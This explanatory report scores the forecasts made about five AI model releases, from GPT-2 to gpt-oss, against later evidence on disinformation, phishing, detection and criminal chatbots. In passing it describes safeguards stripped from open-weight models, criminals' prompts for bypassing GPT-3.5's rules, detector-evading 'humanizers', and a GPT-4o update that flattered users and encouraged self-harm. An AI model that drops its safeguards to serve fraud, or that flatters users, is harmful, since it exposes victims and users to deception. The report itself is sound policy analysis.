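# Predicted and actual consequences of landmark AI model releases, from GPT-2 to gpt-oss

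## Which releases and predictions are being scored, and by what standard?

When a company finishes training an AI language model, it decides who may use the model and in what form. Five such decisions between 2019 and 2025, by the American companies OpenAI and Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek, became landmarks in a long debate over open release. Critics forecast spam, fraud and malware. Developers promised scientific and commercial gains, and in some cases said their tests had found no serious added danger. By December 2026 enough time has passed to compare these statements with what happened, but doing so requires some definitions and a rule for judging whether a statement was right.

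### Weights and access

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word. Its weights, or parameters, are the learned numbers it uses to turn an input into that prediction (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report*). Engineers state a model's size as its number of parameters. The weights are stored as computer files, and anyone with the files and large enough hardware can run and alter the model.

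Most people never handle a model's weights; they use an application that sends their requests to the developer's computers. Bengio and colleagues order the options by how much access they give. At the lowest level, a company keeps its model entirely to itself. The next levels are a chatbot, then a programming interface (an API) through which other firms' software can send requests, then the option to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data to change what it does. At all these levels the weights stay with the developer or its partners, and the model counts as closed. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Its developer may still keep the training code private, as Meta does with its Llama models, so "open source", the term companies prefer, usually overstates how open the model is.

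*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists five ways in which open-weight models differ from closed ones. More people can get them, and users can customise them further. They can run on local machines, so a hospital or bank need not send private records to an outside company. The developer cannot see what users do with them or take them back. The same property often supports opposite predictions. For example, fine-tuning lets a small team adapt a model to a language that large companies neglect, but it also lets a fraudster remove the model's refusals.

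A company can't recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and liable to encourage self-harm. OpenAI ran the model on its own service, so it was able to put the previous version back. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, which users were downloading more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face. OpenAI could stop offering those files but couldn't delete them from other people's disks. Hosting sites can take a model down, and Bengio and colleagues count that as a significant barrier for casual users, though a motivated user can look for a copy elsewhere. A company that withholds its weights can therefore still publish them later, but it can't undo publication.

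### The five releases

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2 and announced that the company would not publish the full model. OpenAI released a version with 124 million parameters instead. It released a 355-million-parameter version in May and a 774-million-parameter version in August, according to its six-month follow-up. The full model followed in November. This approach, called staged release, was meant to leave time between versions to study risks and benefits, according to the company's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019).

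LLaMA's case involves two events, a restricted release and the spread of the full model online. In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), Meta required researchers to apply for the weights and said it would decide case by case. Within days the full model was on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Guzman (2023), in *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I*, reported that it had reached the message board 4chan and that anyone could now download it and tamper with it. Meta called this a leak. In a U.S. Senate letter (2023) to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley put the word in quotation marks and argued that, with protections so thin, Meta should have known the model would spread.

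Meta made the weights of Llama 2, LLaMA's successor, broadly available in 2023 and did the same with Llama 3.1 405B a year later. Meta's *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024) offered the weights for download and for the first time allowed developers to use Llama's outputs to improve other models, including through distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The licence still required any company with more than 700 million monthly users at the release date to ask Meta for a separate licence, according to a comparison of the licence texts, *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024). DeepSeek (2025) released R1 under the much looser MIT licence, invited people to distil and commercialise it freely, and added six smaller models distilled from it. R1 itself has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion at a time, as TestingCatalog reported. The gpt-oss models, in two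 sizes, were OpenAI's first open-weight language models since GPT-2.

| Release | Date | Size (parameters) | Terms of access | Developer's stated reason | Main warning or assurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | 14 Feb 2019; full model Nov 2019 | 1.5 billion | Small version first, full weights after nine months | Concern about deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale; time for debate | Warning by OpenAI: fake news, impersonation, faked social media posts, spam and phishing |
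| LLaMA (Meta) | 24 Feb 2023; leak within days | 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion | Noncommercial, for approved researchers; after the leak, anyone | Research by people without large computing resources | Warning by two senators: spam, fraud, malware, privacy violations, harassment |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 23 July 2024 | 405 billion | Download under Meta's own licence | Innovation, wider access, less concentrated power | Assurance by Meta: no meaningful uplift detected for cyber, chemical or biological attacks |
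| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 20 Jan 2025 | 671 billion | Download under the MIT licence | Strengthening the open-source community | Assurance by DeepSeek: a late training stage aimed at harmlessness |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Aug 2025 | About 120 billion and 20 billion | Download under the Apache 2.0 licence | Access for organisations that cannot afford or use closed models | Assurance by OpenAI: even versions fine-tuned to be dangerous stayed below its "high" capability thresholds |

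In the Llama 3.1 row, "uplift" means how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with the tools they already had.

### Misuse forecasts, benefit claims and safety assurances

A misuse forecast is a prediction that people will do harm with the model. Most are imprecise. OpenAI wrote in 2019 that people could use systems like GPT-2 to generate misleading news or automate phishing, but gave no date or number. The senators found it easy to imagine spammers and cybercriminals adopting LLaMA. Read literally, a prediction that people "could" misuse a model comes true with a single case. But OpenAI held back its best model and said it was worried about abuse at scale, which implied a stronger prediction than a few isolated cases.

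The people who predicted harms often predicted benefits too. In its announcement, OpenAI foresaw writing assistants, better dialogue agents, translation and speech recognition. The senators acknowledged that open access can help a larger community find and fix flaws, and can keep a few corporations from dominating the field. Meta made the broadest claims, saying that LLaMA would help researchers work on bias, toxicity and misinformation, and that Llama 3.1 would "supercharge innovation". Market forecasts also count as benefit claims, because cheap open models that undercut closed ones would benefit buyers, even if they hurt sellers.

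Safety assurances are statements that a release adds no serious danger. Both developers and critics who want a model released make them. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described the academic reaction to OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 as largely negative. These researchers said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except publicity, which amounts to a safety assurance.

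Later assurances rest on different kinds of tests. Meta's *Expanding our open source large language models responsibly* (2024) reported uplift tests, run with outside experts, of whether Llama 3.1 405B would help low- and moderately skilled attackers with chemical or biological weapons more than the internet would. Three days later, the advocacy group Center for AI Policy objected in *Meta Conducts Limited Safety Testing of Llama 3.1* (2024) that Meta seemed to have tested only the version with its safeguards in place, although researchers had stripped the safeguards from Llama 2 for $200. OpenAI ran a harsher test on gpt-oss by adversarially fine-tuning the models before release and measuring the result. DeepSeek's technical paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes a second round of reinforcement learning (training by reward) meant to make the model more helpful and less harmful. This describes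 what the company tried to do, which is a much weaker assurance than a measured result.

### Marginal risk and the counterfactual

Someone who writes a phishing email with an open-weight model has misused it. It is harder to say whether the release left the world worse off, because the same person might have written the email by hand or with a closed chatbot.

Kapoor and colleagues address this difficulty with the concept of marginal risk, which they define as the extent to which open models increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies, such as web search, already pose. Some of the same researchers had urged this approach in an earlier policy brief, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises. Kapoor and colleagues then turned it into six steps in their 2024 paper. An analyst identifies the threat and the attacker,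 establishes how much of the harm already exists, lists the current defences, provides evidence of the added risk, estimates how easily society could defend against it, and states the assumptions behind the analysis. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published misuse studies against these steps and found six incomplete. Those six are therefore insufficient evidence of added risk, though not necessarily wrong.

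The concept of marginal risk can support either side. In two trial assessments, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities and considerable for non-consensual sexual images of real people.

How risky a release looks depends on the baseline. Meta compared Llama 3.1 with the internet. The same model might have looked more dangerous beside a closed service that blocks harmful requests, and no more dangerous beside an equally capable open-weight model. Bengio and colleagues keep the 2024 idea of marginal risk and define it as the extent to which a release counterfactually increases societal risk beyond that from existing models and other technologies. They warn that small increases can accumulate over successive releases into a large one. GPT-2's staged release shows how the baseline changes the size of the increase.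 In a survey by Cornell University researchers, people rated the credibility of the model's text, out of 10, at 6.07 for the medium version, 6.72 for the next and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI cited the small final increase of 0.19 points as a reason to publish the largest version. The increase from the medium version was 0.84. Credibility is only a stand-in for risk, but the choice of baseline would matter just as much with a better measure.

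The counterfactual is what would have happened had the release decision been different. The effect of a release is then a subtraction:

effect = outcome with the release − outcome under the alternative

Nobody observes what would have happened if a model had not been published. The alternative to publishing could also mean several things: permanent secrecy, access through a service, publication a year later, or a rival publishing something similar. OpenAI acknowledged in 2019 that some researchers had the technical capacity to reproduce GPT-2 and publish their version.

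Kapoor and colleagues designed their framework only for risks, and they say that it neither weighs benefits against risks nor counts the downsides of keeping a model closed. For a fair comparison, benefits should also be measured against what would have happened without the release. A medical start-up's use of Llama counts as a benefit of Llama's release only to the extent that the start-up would have done worse with the available alternatives.

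### Five tests

Five questions apply to every prediction. Did the predicted event happen? When did it happen, compared with the date the forecaster gave or implied? How large was it, in people, messages, companies or money? How severe was the harm, or how much did the benefit matter to those who received it? Did this release cause it, meaning that less of it would have happened otherwise? Scale and severity need separate answers because an event can be large but mild, such as a million spam messages that filters catch, or small but severe, such as a single poisoning.

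A forecast that named no date or quantity cannot be scored on timing or scale, so the report can only record what happened. Harm that would support a misuse forecast counts against a safety assurance. A lack of reported harm is weaker evidence than it seems, whether against a forecast or for an assurance, because no developer can monitor what people do with downloaded weights. Every test must therefore allow "undecided" as a result.

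An invented case shows how the answers can differ. Suppose a company publishes the weights of a model named Heron. A critic predicts that within six months criminals will use Heron to send false invoices to hundreds of hospitals, that the losses will force hospitals to close wards, and that none of this would happen if the company offered Heron only through a monitored service. Fifteen months later, police arrest a man who used Heron to write forty false invoices to one hospital, which paid one of them, for $3,000. Police also find an earlier batch on his laptop, just as convincing, that he wrote with a closed chatbot before switching to Heron to save the subscription fee.

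| Test | What the critic predicted | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | Criminals send hospitals false invoices written with Heron | One man did | Pass |
| Timing | Within six months | After fifteen months | Fail |
| Scale | Hundreds of hospitals | One hospital, forty invoices | Fail |
| Severity | Losses that close wards | A loss of $3,000 | Fail |
| Cause | Monitored access would have prevented it | He had already done the same with a closed chatbot | Fail |

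A newspaper could truthfully report that the critic had foreseen the crime, even if the company was also right that Heron's release had made almost no difference. The result on one test also doesn't determine the results on the others. If the man had turned to Heron because the closed chatbot refused his requests, the critic would arguably pass on cause but still fail on timing, scale and severity. If the police had never recovered the laptop, the mark for cause would be "undecided".

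## Did GPT-2 bring the machine-written fake news and spam that OpenAI feared?

In February 2019 OpenAI warned that people might use models like GPT-2 to generate misleading news articles, impersonate others online, automate abusive or faked posts on social media, and automate spam and phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money). Most of these misuses had become common by 2024, but people used later and far better models for them. There is almost no evidence that anyone succeeded with GPT-2.

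### The warning and its critics

OpenAI argued that text generators, together with tools for faking images, audio and video, were making disinformation campaigns cheaper to run. It reported that GPT-2 produced reasonable text about half the time on familiar topics such as Brexit and could do badly on technical ones. The company called its decision to withhold the model an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

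Within about a week, AI researchers were accusing OpenAI of a media stunt, Axios reported in *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* (2019). Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine learning research at Nvidia, said "We're still very far away from the risks." Sam Bowman of New York University thought the compromise would slow researchers down without any real long-term effect on safety. But Kristian Hammond of Northwestern University called the decision "amazingly responsible", and Howard, who had written up the academics' objections, told Axios that OpenAI had done the right thing but explained it badly.

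Hugh Zhang, a researcher at Stanford University, argued for publishing the model in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). Zhang distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as Photoshop. Governments have to restrict access to bombs because knowing about a bomb doesn't protect anyone from it. A doctored photograph loses most of its power once people know how easy doctoring is, and Zhang expected the same of machine-written text. He also argued that secrecy would harm research, because AI researchers build on one another's published models and other laboratories might copy OpenAI's example.

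Zhang added that GPT-2's text was too incoherent to misuse directly. In OpenAI's showcase story, for example, a newly discovered species of unicorn has one horn in the first sentence and four in the next. A correction to the essay weakened this point. Zhang had linked to the wrong page of samples, and the model's unselected writing was much closer to the showcase than the essay first suggested.

### What the staged release revealed

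OpenAI gave a different reason at each stage of the release. It published the 355-million-parameter version in May partly because it believed that many groups could already train something similar. It also released about 250,000 sample texts from each of the four sizes, including the two it was still withholding, so that others could study them and build detectors. By August, when it published the 774-million version, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had made their own copies of GPT-2. By November, other developers had also released larger models, so withholding the 1.5-billion version could have protected very little. OpenAI published it that month as planned, to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

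Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain of the non-profit Politiwatch tested whether readers would believe GPT-2's text. *Not Your Father's Bots*, their article for *Foreign Affairs*, reprinted in *Al Majalla*, describes the first experiment. They gave the public version of GPT-2 the first two paragraphs of a *New York Times* story about the seizure of a North Korean ship, had it write 20 continuations, and picked the three most convincing. Then 500 people read the opening followed by either one of these three or the rest of the real article. Between 58% and 72% of readers found the machine-written versions credible, depending on the continuation, compared with 83% for the real article. Because people had written the opening and chosen the samples, the experiment measured what a propagandist could do with GPT-2's help rather than what the model could do alone.

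*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* includes as an appendix a second experiment by Kreps and McCain, in which they did not hand-pick the stories. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, a program removed stray advertisements, and 200 people per model each read one story. Readers rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, and the researchers combined the ratings into the credibility scores that OpenAI cited when it published the full model. The scores rose with model size, from 6.07 to 6.72 to 6.91 out of 10. The gap between the two largest models was not statistically significant, though Kreps and McCain expected that it would be with a larger sample. They also tested the models one after another on a single news topic, so part of any difference could come from differences between the groups of readers.

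One reader commented that a story mentioned two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Others spotted errors or missing sources but still rated the story credible because it seemed plausible. Some suspected fake news, but nobody wrote that a machine might be the author. This weakens Zhang's argument, at least in 2019, when few people had heard of text generators. Such stories wouldn't necessarily change votes or opinions. In Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times*, Kreps and McCain noted that most readers don't necessarily change their minds after seeing misinformation. They worried more that a flood of it would entrench existing views or make people stop listening.

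Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined whether extremists could use GPT-2. They fine-tuned four copies of the model, one each on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist-Leninist and anarchist writing. Each copy then continued the phrase "The greatest danger facing the world today is" in the vocabulary of its own ideology. When the researchers used software to group the texts by topic, the groups largely matched the four ideologies. But the copies sometimes strayed from their ideologies, as when the white supremacist one called for the destruction of Christianity.

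*The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (McGuffie and Newhouse, 2020) described the practical limits of this method. Training took 10 to 12 hours on a modest rented computer, and a copy trained on one ideology could not easily switch to another. GPT-3, OpenAI's next model, needed only a few example posts in the request. The Middlebury work therefore showed that a patient extremist with some technical skill could have automated propaganda in 2019, but it did not show that any extremist had done so.

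### Was detection as hard as OpenAI expected?

OpenAI also predicted that telling machine text from human text by content alone would be a long-term challenge and would get harder as models grew. Its early results were consistent with this. A simple detector based on words and word pairs was right 88% of the time on text from the smallest GPT-2 and 74% on text from the largest. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. A stronger detector, built on the language model RoBERTa, was right about 95% of the time on text from the largest.

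OpenAI said that this was too low to rely on without other evidence, and that a detector in real use would probably need 99.9% to 99.99%. This sounds excessive until one works through a case. Suppose a website receives 10,000 posts, of which 1% are machine-written, and that its detector catches 95% of machine text and wrongly flags 5% of human text. (The second figure is an assumption.) The detector catches 95 of the 100 machine-written posts. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 human ones. The share of alarms that are wrong is:

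495 / (495 + 95) ≈ 0.84

So people wrote about five of every six texts that the detector flags on the website. OpenAI had tested the detector on equal amounts of human and machine text, where the same error rates would make only one flag in twenty wrong. If the detector flagged just 0.1% of human text, about one flag in eleven on the website would be wrong.

Some critics thought that OpenAI was making detection harder by withholding the model. Vanya Cohen, who had helped recreate GPT-2 as a student at Brown University, argued in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that large language models were the best tools for spotting their own output. OpenAI's results only partly support this. RoBERTa, which doesn't generate text, detected GPT-2's writing better than a GPT-2 of equivalent capacity did. Researchers can train such a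 detector without the model's weights, using samples of its text, which OpenAI had published in May.

For several years the forecast looked right and did not seem to understate the problem. OpenAI launched a public detector for AI-written text in January 2023 and withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy, according to the notice on *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023). In OpenAI's tests, the detector had caught 26% of machine-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written text, as the law firm Foley & Lardner noted in *Can AI Detect AI*.

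Commercial detectors have since become much better at catching machine-written text that nobody has tried to disguise. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested 1,992 passages and found near-zero error rates for one product, Pangram, while open-source detectors wrongly flagged up to 78% of human text. In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested three commercial detectors on text that leading models had written from a plain request, and the detectors missed at most 1% of it. Two of the three wrongly flagged none of 495 human passages, and the third flagged 4%. But zero false alarms in 495 passages is still compatible with a true rate of about 0.6%, which would make more than a third of alarms wrong on the website described above.

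Detectors do worse on disguised text. When Epoch AI showed the models five passages by a particular author and asked them to imitate the style, the detectors missed between 10% and 18% of the results, and about a quarter or more of the scientific writing. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial "humanizer", a program that rewrites text to evade detectors. The researchers had a model rewrite the abstracts of 642 academic papers or write new ones from the articles, then ran the results through the humanizer. Pangram and a rival, GPTZero, missed more than 96% of them. The detectors also flagged between 38% and 80% of the abstracts that the model had only polished, before any humanizing, although they flagged none of the unedited abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Humanizers are now an established business, and *Humanized but Still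 True* (2026) describes monthly leaderboards that rank 11 to 14 of them.

OpenAI was wrong to expect that text from bigger models would necessarily be harder to detect, since detectors now catch almost all undisguised text from models far better than GPT-2. But the forecast has held up for people who try to avoid detection, as the propagandists and phishers OpenAI feared have good reason to do.

### The misuse OpenAI saw between 2019 and 2022

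When OpenAI published the full GPT-2 in November 2019, it said it had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its staff had been watching forums where people organise disinformation and harassment. They found some talk of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but nobody writing code to do it, and the people discussing it seemed to know little about machine learning. *Release Strategies* concluded that threats from less skilled groups were "not as immediate as we previously thought". The February warning had given no date, but this conclusion implies that OpenAI had expected trouble sooner.

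OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), covered another six months. It reported less experimentation with misuse since the spring of 2019 and no successful deployments. It also reported that professional threat analysts had seen no discernible change in the types of state-backed hacking operations that might benefit from language models. This evidence came from OpenAI, which had made both the model and the forecast, and which would not have noticed a spammer quietly running GPT-2 at home. Still, the full weights had been public since November 2019, and if withholding them had been preventing a wave of abuse, some sign of it should have appeared after that. The delay probably prevented little misuse, though it did give researchers time to build detectors.

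OpenAI could see misuse of GPT-3 much more easily, because customers could use the model only through the company's own service. OpenAI said in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) that it had stopped hundreds of people or groups trying to misuse GPT-3. Its risk assessments had concentrated on political influence operations, and it had limited the length of GPT-3's answers because past propagandists had written long articles. A pilot study found that such limits had little effect on rule-breaking. The misuse OpenAI found included spam for dubious medical products and users role-playing racist fantasies, neither of which had featured as prominently in its early assessments. OpenAI did not publish counts, so it is unclear whether these were more common than disinformation. The company had listed spam as a risk in 2019 but gave it less weight in later planning.

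These findings don't transfer well to models that people download. OpenAI could review what customers planned to build, limit how much text they generated and close their accounts. Nobody has comparable records for GPT-2. The users probably differed too, since a fraudster who expects a ban has a reason to choose a model that nobody monitors. But GPT-3 wrote so much better than GPT-2 that some spammers may have risked losing an account to use it. The hundreds of cases therefore can't serve as a minimum or a maximum for misuse of downloaded weights. OpenAI also said in a footnote that its lessons applied mainly to companies offering models through a service.

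### The four misuses by 2026

Three of the four misuses clearly became common, about four years after the warning. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019, published a reassessment of the episode in 2024.

| Misuse | When it became common | Kind of model | Verdict on the 2019 warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading news | 2023–24 | Chatbots of the ChatGPT generation | Correct, but not for GPT-2 |
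| Impersonation | Probably 2023–24 | Chatbots, alongside faked audio and video | Undecided for text alone |
| Abusive or faked social media content | Faked reviews from 2023; no good figures for abuse | Chatbots of the ChatGPT generation | Correct for faked content, undecided for abuse |
| Spam and phishing | Spam visible by 2022; phishing common in 2023 | GPT-3 through OpenAI's service, then chatbots | Correct, but not for GPT-2 |

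The dates are based mainly on figures that *Risks & Benefits of LLMs & GenAI for Platform Integrity, Healthcare Diagnostics* (2025) collects from companies, several of which sell protection against the problem they measure. The rating company NewsGuard found that the number of AI-written news sites grew by more than 1,500% between May 2023 and April 2024. Some of these sites belong to organised campaigns, including the Russian network CopyCop. The count doesn't measure how many people read the sites, so the severity of this misuse is still unclear.

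The security company Trend Micro reported a 31-fold rise in AI-generated email threats during 2023. The exact figure is unreliable because it depends on recognising machine-written email, but a rise is consistent with what researchers have shown the new models can do. *Network Intrusion Detection* (2025), a survey, describes an experiment in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote personalised phishing messages for more than 600 British members of parliament. It also describes a 2024 study in which a language model wrote emails posing as internal company messages, which fooled employees as effectively as ones written by communications professionals.

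That second study is also the best evidence on impersonation, along with warnings such as one in *Generative AI Models* (2024) that a fraudster could copy an executive's writing style to get an employee to send money abroad. The study and the warnings concern only what is possible. Reports of AI-enabled scams rose by 456% between May 2023 and April 2024, but they cover much more than written impersonation.

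The nearest measure of faked content on social media is of Google reviews. Originality.ai, which sells one of the detectors that Epoch AI tested, estimated that AI-written reviews began to surge in 2023. Its detector wrongly flagged 4% of human passages in that test, so its estimates are especially doubtful for earlier years, when the true share was small. GPT-2 could in principle already write fake reviews. In 2019, academic researchers fine-tuned its smallest version, which OpenAI had considered safe to publish from the start, to write convincing ones for Yelp and Amazon.

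## Did the leaked LLaMA weights lead to the fraud and malware that critics predicted?

Fraudsters and malware writers started using language models in 2023, the year LLaMA leaked, but nearly all the criminal chatbots that researchers traced that year ran on closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The best-documented misuse of the leaked weights is in sexual chatbots. The Llama models that Meta later released deliberately have a longer record of misuse, including sexual role-play services and probably a Russian propaganda network.

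### From approved researchers to BitTorrent

On 3 March 2023, a week after Meta began offering LLaMA to approved researchers, somebody posted a download link on 4chan, according to Future Timeline's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*. Copies spread quickly. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reports that somebody asked Meta, on the project's GitHub page, to add the link there. Meta acknowledged that some people had tried to get around the approval process, but defended its approach as a balance between responsibility and openness. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* notes that the company continued to share LLaMA with approved researchers.

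The warnings began at once. "Get ready for loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts," wrote cybersecurity researcher Jeffrey Ladish. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that Meta had ended up in the worst position of all because the general public still couldn't easily get the model, but any malicious person could find it. Jack Clark, who had left OpenAI and co-founded its rival Anthropic, worried more generally that nobody knew everything these models could do, so each widely shared model gave someone another chance to discover a dangerous ability. Others expected practical limits to slow misuse. AI researcher Stella Biderman pointed out that most people did not own hardware that could run the largest version.

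Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University doubted that a wave of misuse was coming. In AI as Normal Technology's *The LLaMA is out of the bag*, written ten days after Meta's announcement, they noted that slightly weaker models such as GPT-J had been available for years without a single documented malicious use outside research. They distinguished malicious use, which is meant to harm the recipient, from cheating on homework or filling a website with filler text. They also argued that writing lies is already cheap, so making it cheaper would not help propagandists much. Spammers, they suggested, struggle to find gullible victims rather than to write messages. (They later withdrew one piece of support for this last point, a theory that Nigerian scammers write implausible emails on purpose, after a researcher who had done fieldwork there objected.)

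Narayanan and Kapoor said what would change their minds, which was unusual in this debate. They thought people should worry less if there were still no reports of malicious use after a few more months. They would count it as evidence against open release if criminals began using malware written with language models in real attacks, or if open models enabled more of this misuse than ChatGPT did.

### The senators' letter

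On 6 June 2023, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley, the leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), wrote to Zuckerberg that people might use LLaMA to send spam, commit fraud, write malware, invade privacy, harass others or generate obscene material involving children.

The senators' most concrete evidence was a comparison of LLaMA with ChatGPT. When asked to write a note pretending to be someone's son who needs money to get out of trouble, ChatGPT refused and LLaMA complied. LLaMA also produced answers involving self-harm, crime and antisemitism. This showed that LLaMA lacked ChatGPT's safeguards, but not that anyone had used it for fraud. The senators also gave two mild examples of what people had already done with LLaMA. Some users had it write Tinder profiles and automate their conversations with matches. Stanford researchers had built a chatbot called Alpaca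 on LLaMA, then took it down because it gave false and troubling answers.

The senators took their examples of serious harm from other models. People had used Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, to make pornographic fakes of real people. The senators acknowledged that criminals had also misused ChatGPT, a closed model, for malware, phishing and fraud. They claimed only that the owners of closed models could update and control them once abuse appeared, not that such models were safe.

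Besides arguing that Meta should have foreseen the leak, the senators said that it had apparently done no meaningful risk assessment. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, what it had done to prevent a leak, and whether it was tracking the model's use in fraud and spam on its own platforms. On the leak itself they had a strong case. Thousands of people had access to the weights, according to AI as Normal Technology. Suppose that 3,000 people did, and that each independently had just a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking them. The probability that nobody leaks them is:

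0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05

Under these assumptions, a leak was about 95% likely. Meta could have lowered the odds by approving fewer people or by letting researchers use LLaMA through a service, an option the senators raised.

Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but told staff that Meta remained committed to open science, VentureBeat reported. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, called the letter a threat to open source, and William Falcon, who runs Lightning AI, said it almost felt as if OpenAI and Congress were working together. These complaints concern the senators' motives and don't show whether the forecast was right.

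Christopher Manning, the director of Stanford's AI laboratory, agreed that people could use LLaMA for spam and disinformation. He did not consider the risk unacceptable, because LLaMA was weaker than the best closed models and not dramatically larger than earlier open ones. He added that the United Arab Emirates had since published a better model, so Meta's decision had made little difference to how widely language models spread. Vipul Ved Prakash, whose company Together was leading a project to recreate LLaMA's training data, had helped build a widely used spam filter. He said "with confidence that spammers won't be using LLaMA or other LLMs", because cheaper methods existed.

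Prakash was wrong about language models in general, because OpenAI had already caught customers using GPT-3 to write spam for dubious medical products. There is no confirmed case of a spammer using LLaMA, but spammers who run a model privately leave little evidence of which model they used.

### What did criminals' chatbots run on?

*Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a study of chatbots built for cybercrime, provides the most direct evidence on fraud and malware. The study searched 13,353 listings on nine underground marketplaces and forums from November 2022 to October 2023 and found 14 services, most of them paid, that offered to write malicious code, phishing emails or scam websites. It also found 198 publicly accessible chatbots with similar abilities on Poe and FlowGPT, two websites where anyone can set up a chatbot on top of an existing model.

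The services mostly used other companies' models, although their timing fits the warnings about LLaMA well. The first service appeared on 12 April 2023, less than six weeks after the leak, and the number of listings grew from two to twelve in July and August. Lin and colleagues identified the model behind seven services by reading source code, watching network traffic and, in three cases, training a program to recognise each model's style. Six ran on OpenAI models, and the seventh, FreedomGPT, ran on an altered version of Llama 2, which Meta had published openly in July. Of the 198 chatbots on public websites, 180 used OpenAI models and 16 used Anthropic's.

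The remaining two chatbots ran on Pygmalion-13B, which developers had made by fine-tuning Meta's Llama-13B on data that included sexual content. The base model was probably from the leaked generation of LLaMA, although the study's reference list links to a successor, Pygmalion-2. So the leaked model accounts for at most two of the 205 chatbots whose underlying model the researchers identified, or about 1%.

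This percentage doesn't describe cybercrime as a whole. Poe and FlowGPT supply the models themselves, so criminals who ran LLaMA on their own computers would not appear in that sample, and only seven of the paid services had their inner workings exposed. Still, the pattern makes sense for 2023. Criminals could use GPT-3.5 without buying hardware, and people were circulating many prompts for bypassing its rules. OpenAI's older Davinci models, which did not refuse harmful requests, were also better at writing malicious code and phishing material than the two Llama derivatives.

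OpenAI's retirement of its Davinci models also supports the senators' argument for central control. When OpenAI withdrew the models on 4 January 2024, three of the criminal services stopped working. FreedomGPT was still running in March 2024, and anyone could download its altered version of Llama 2. OpenAI withdrew the Davinci models for all users, so it was not targeting the criminal services, but Meta could not have disabled copies of a model that people had already downloaded.

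WormGPT, the most famous of the services, took in $28,325 between 20 July and 12 September 2023, according to payments the researchers traced. Its sellers said they used GPT-J, which the non-profit group EleutherAI had published before LLaMA existed. The researchers could not check this because they paid for WormGPT but never received access, and other customers made the same complaint. If the sellers were telling the truth, criminals were profiting from a model that Narayanan and Kapoor had cited as harmless a few months earlier. But if WormGPT was mostly a scam on other criminals, its income is weak evidence of how many other people it harmed.

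The criminal chatbots weren't very good either. In a survey of 83 Americans, people recognised 78% of the phishing emails from these chatbots, compared with 69% of phishing emails from before GPT-3.5. The researchers also tested 22 programs that the chatbots wrote to attack two known flaws in call-centre software, and none succeeded. They then looked for the chatbots' output among 71 real phishing emails and more than 36,000 phishing pages and found no match. That last result is weak evidence, because the method could catch only text resembling what the researchers had generated themselves.

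All of this describes 2023, and both kinds of model have improved greatly since. Later evidence does not link malware to the leaked LLaMA either. PromptLock, the best-known ransomware to use an open-weight model, ran on gpt-oss.

### Models without safeguards

Many people alter open-weight models so that they no longer refuse harmful requests, then publish the altered models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found 11,598 language models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, that had no working safeguards. The number of new ones appearing each month rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. When given 55 harmful requests, a sample of these models complied 69% of the time, compared with 23% for a sample of ordinary open models.

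Llama was the most common starting point. Of the 5,294 models whose files name a technical design, 2,820 (53%) use Llama's. This probably overstates Meta's share, since other developers can adopt the design and train their own weights. The total of 11,598 models is also easy to misread, because three quarters are compressed copies of others and some, such as Mistral-7B, came from developers who never added safeguards. The growth began a month after the LLaMA leak, but the researchers suggest that Llama became popular because of Llama 2, which was stronger and had a fairly permissive licence.

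10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) used a narrower definition and counted 3,471 models whose safeguards someone had deliberately removed between January 2024 and March 2026. Other people had repackaged them into 8,164 compressed copies, many small enough for a home computer, so the hardware limit that Biderman described largely no longer applies. The copies also make it harder for Hugging Face to remove a model.

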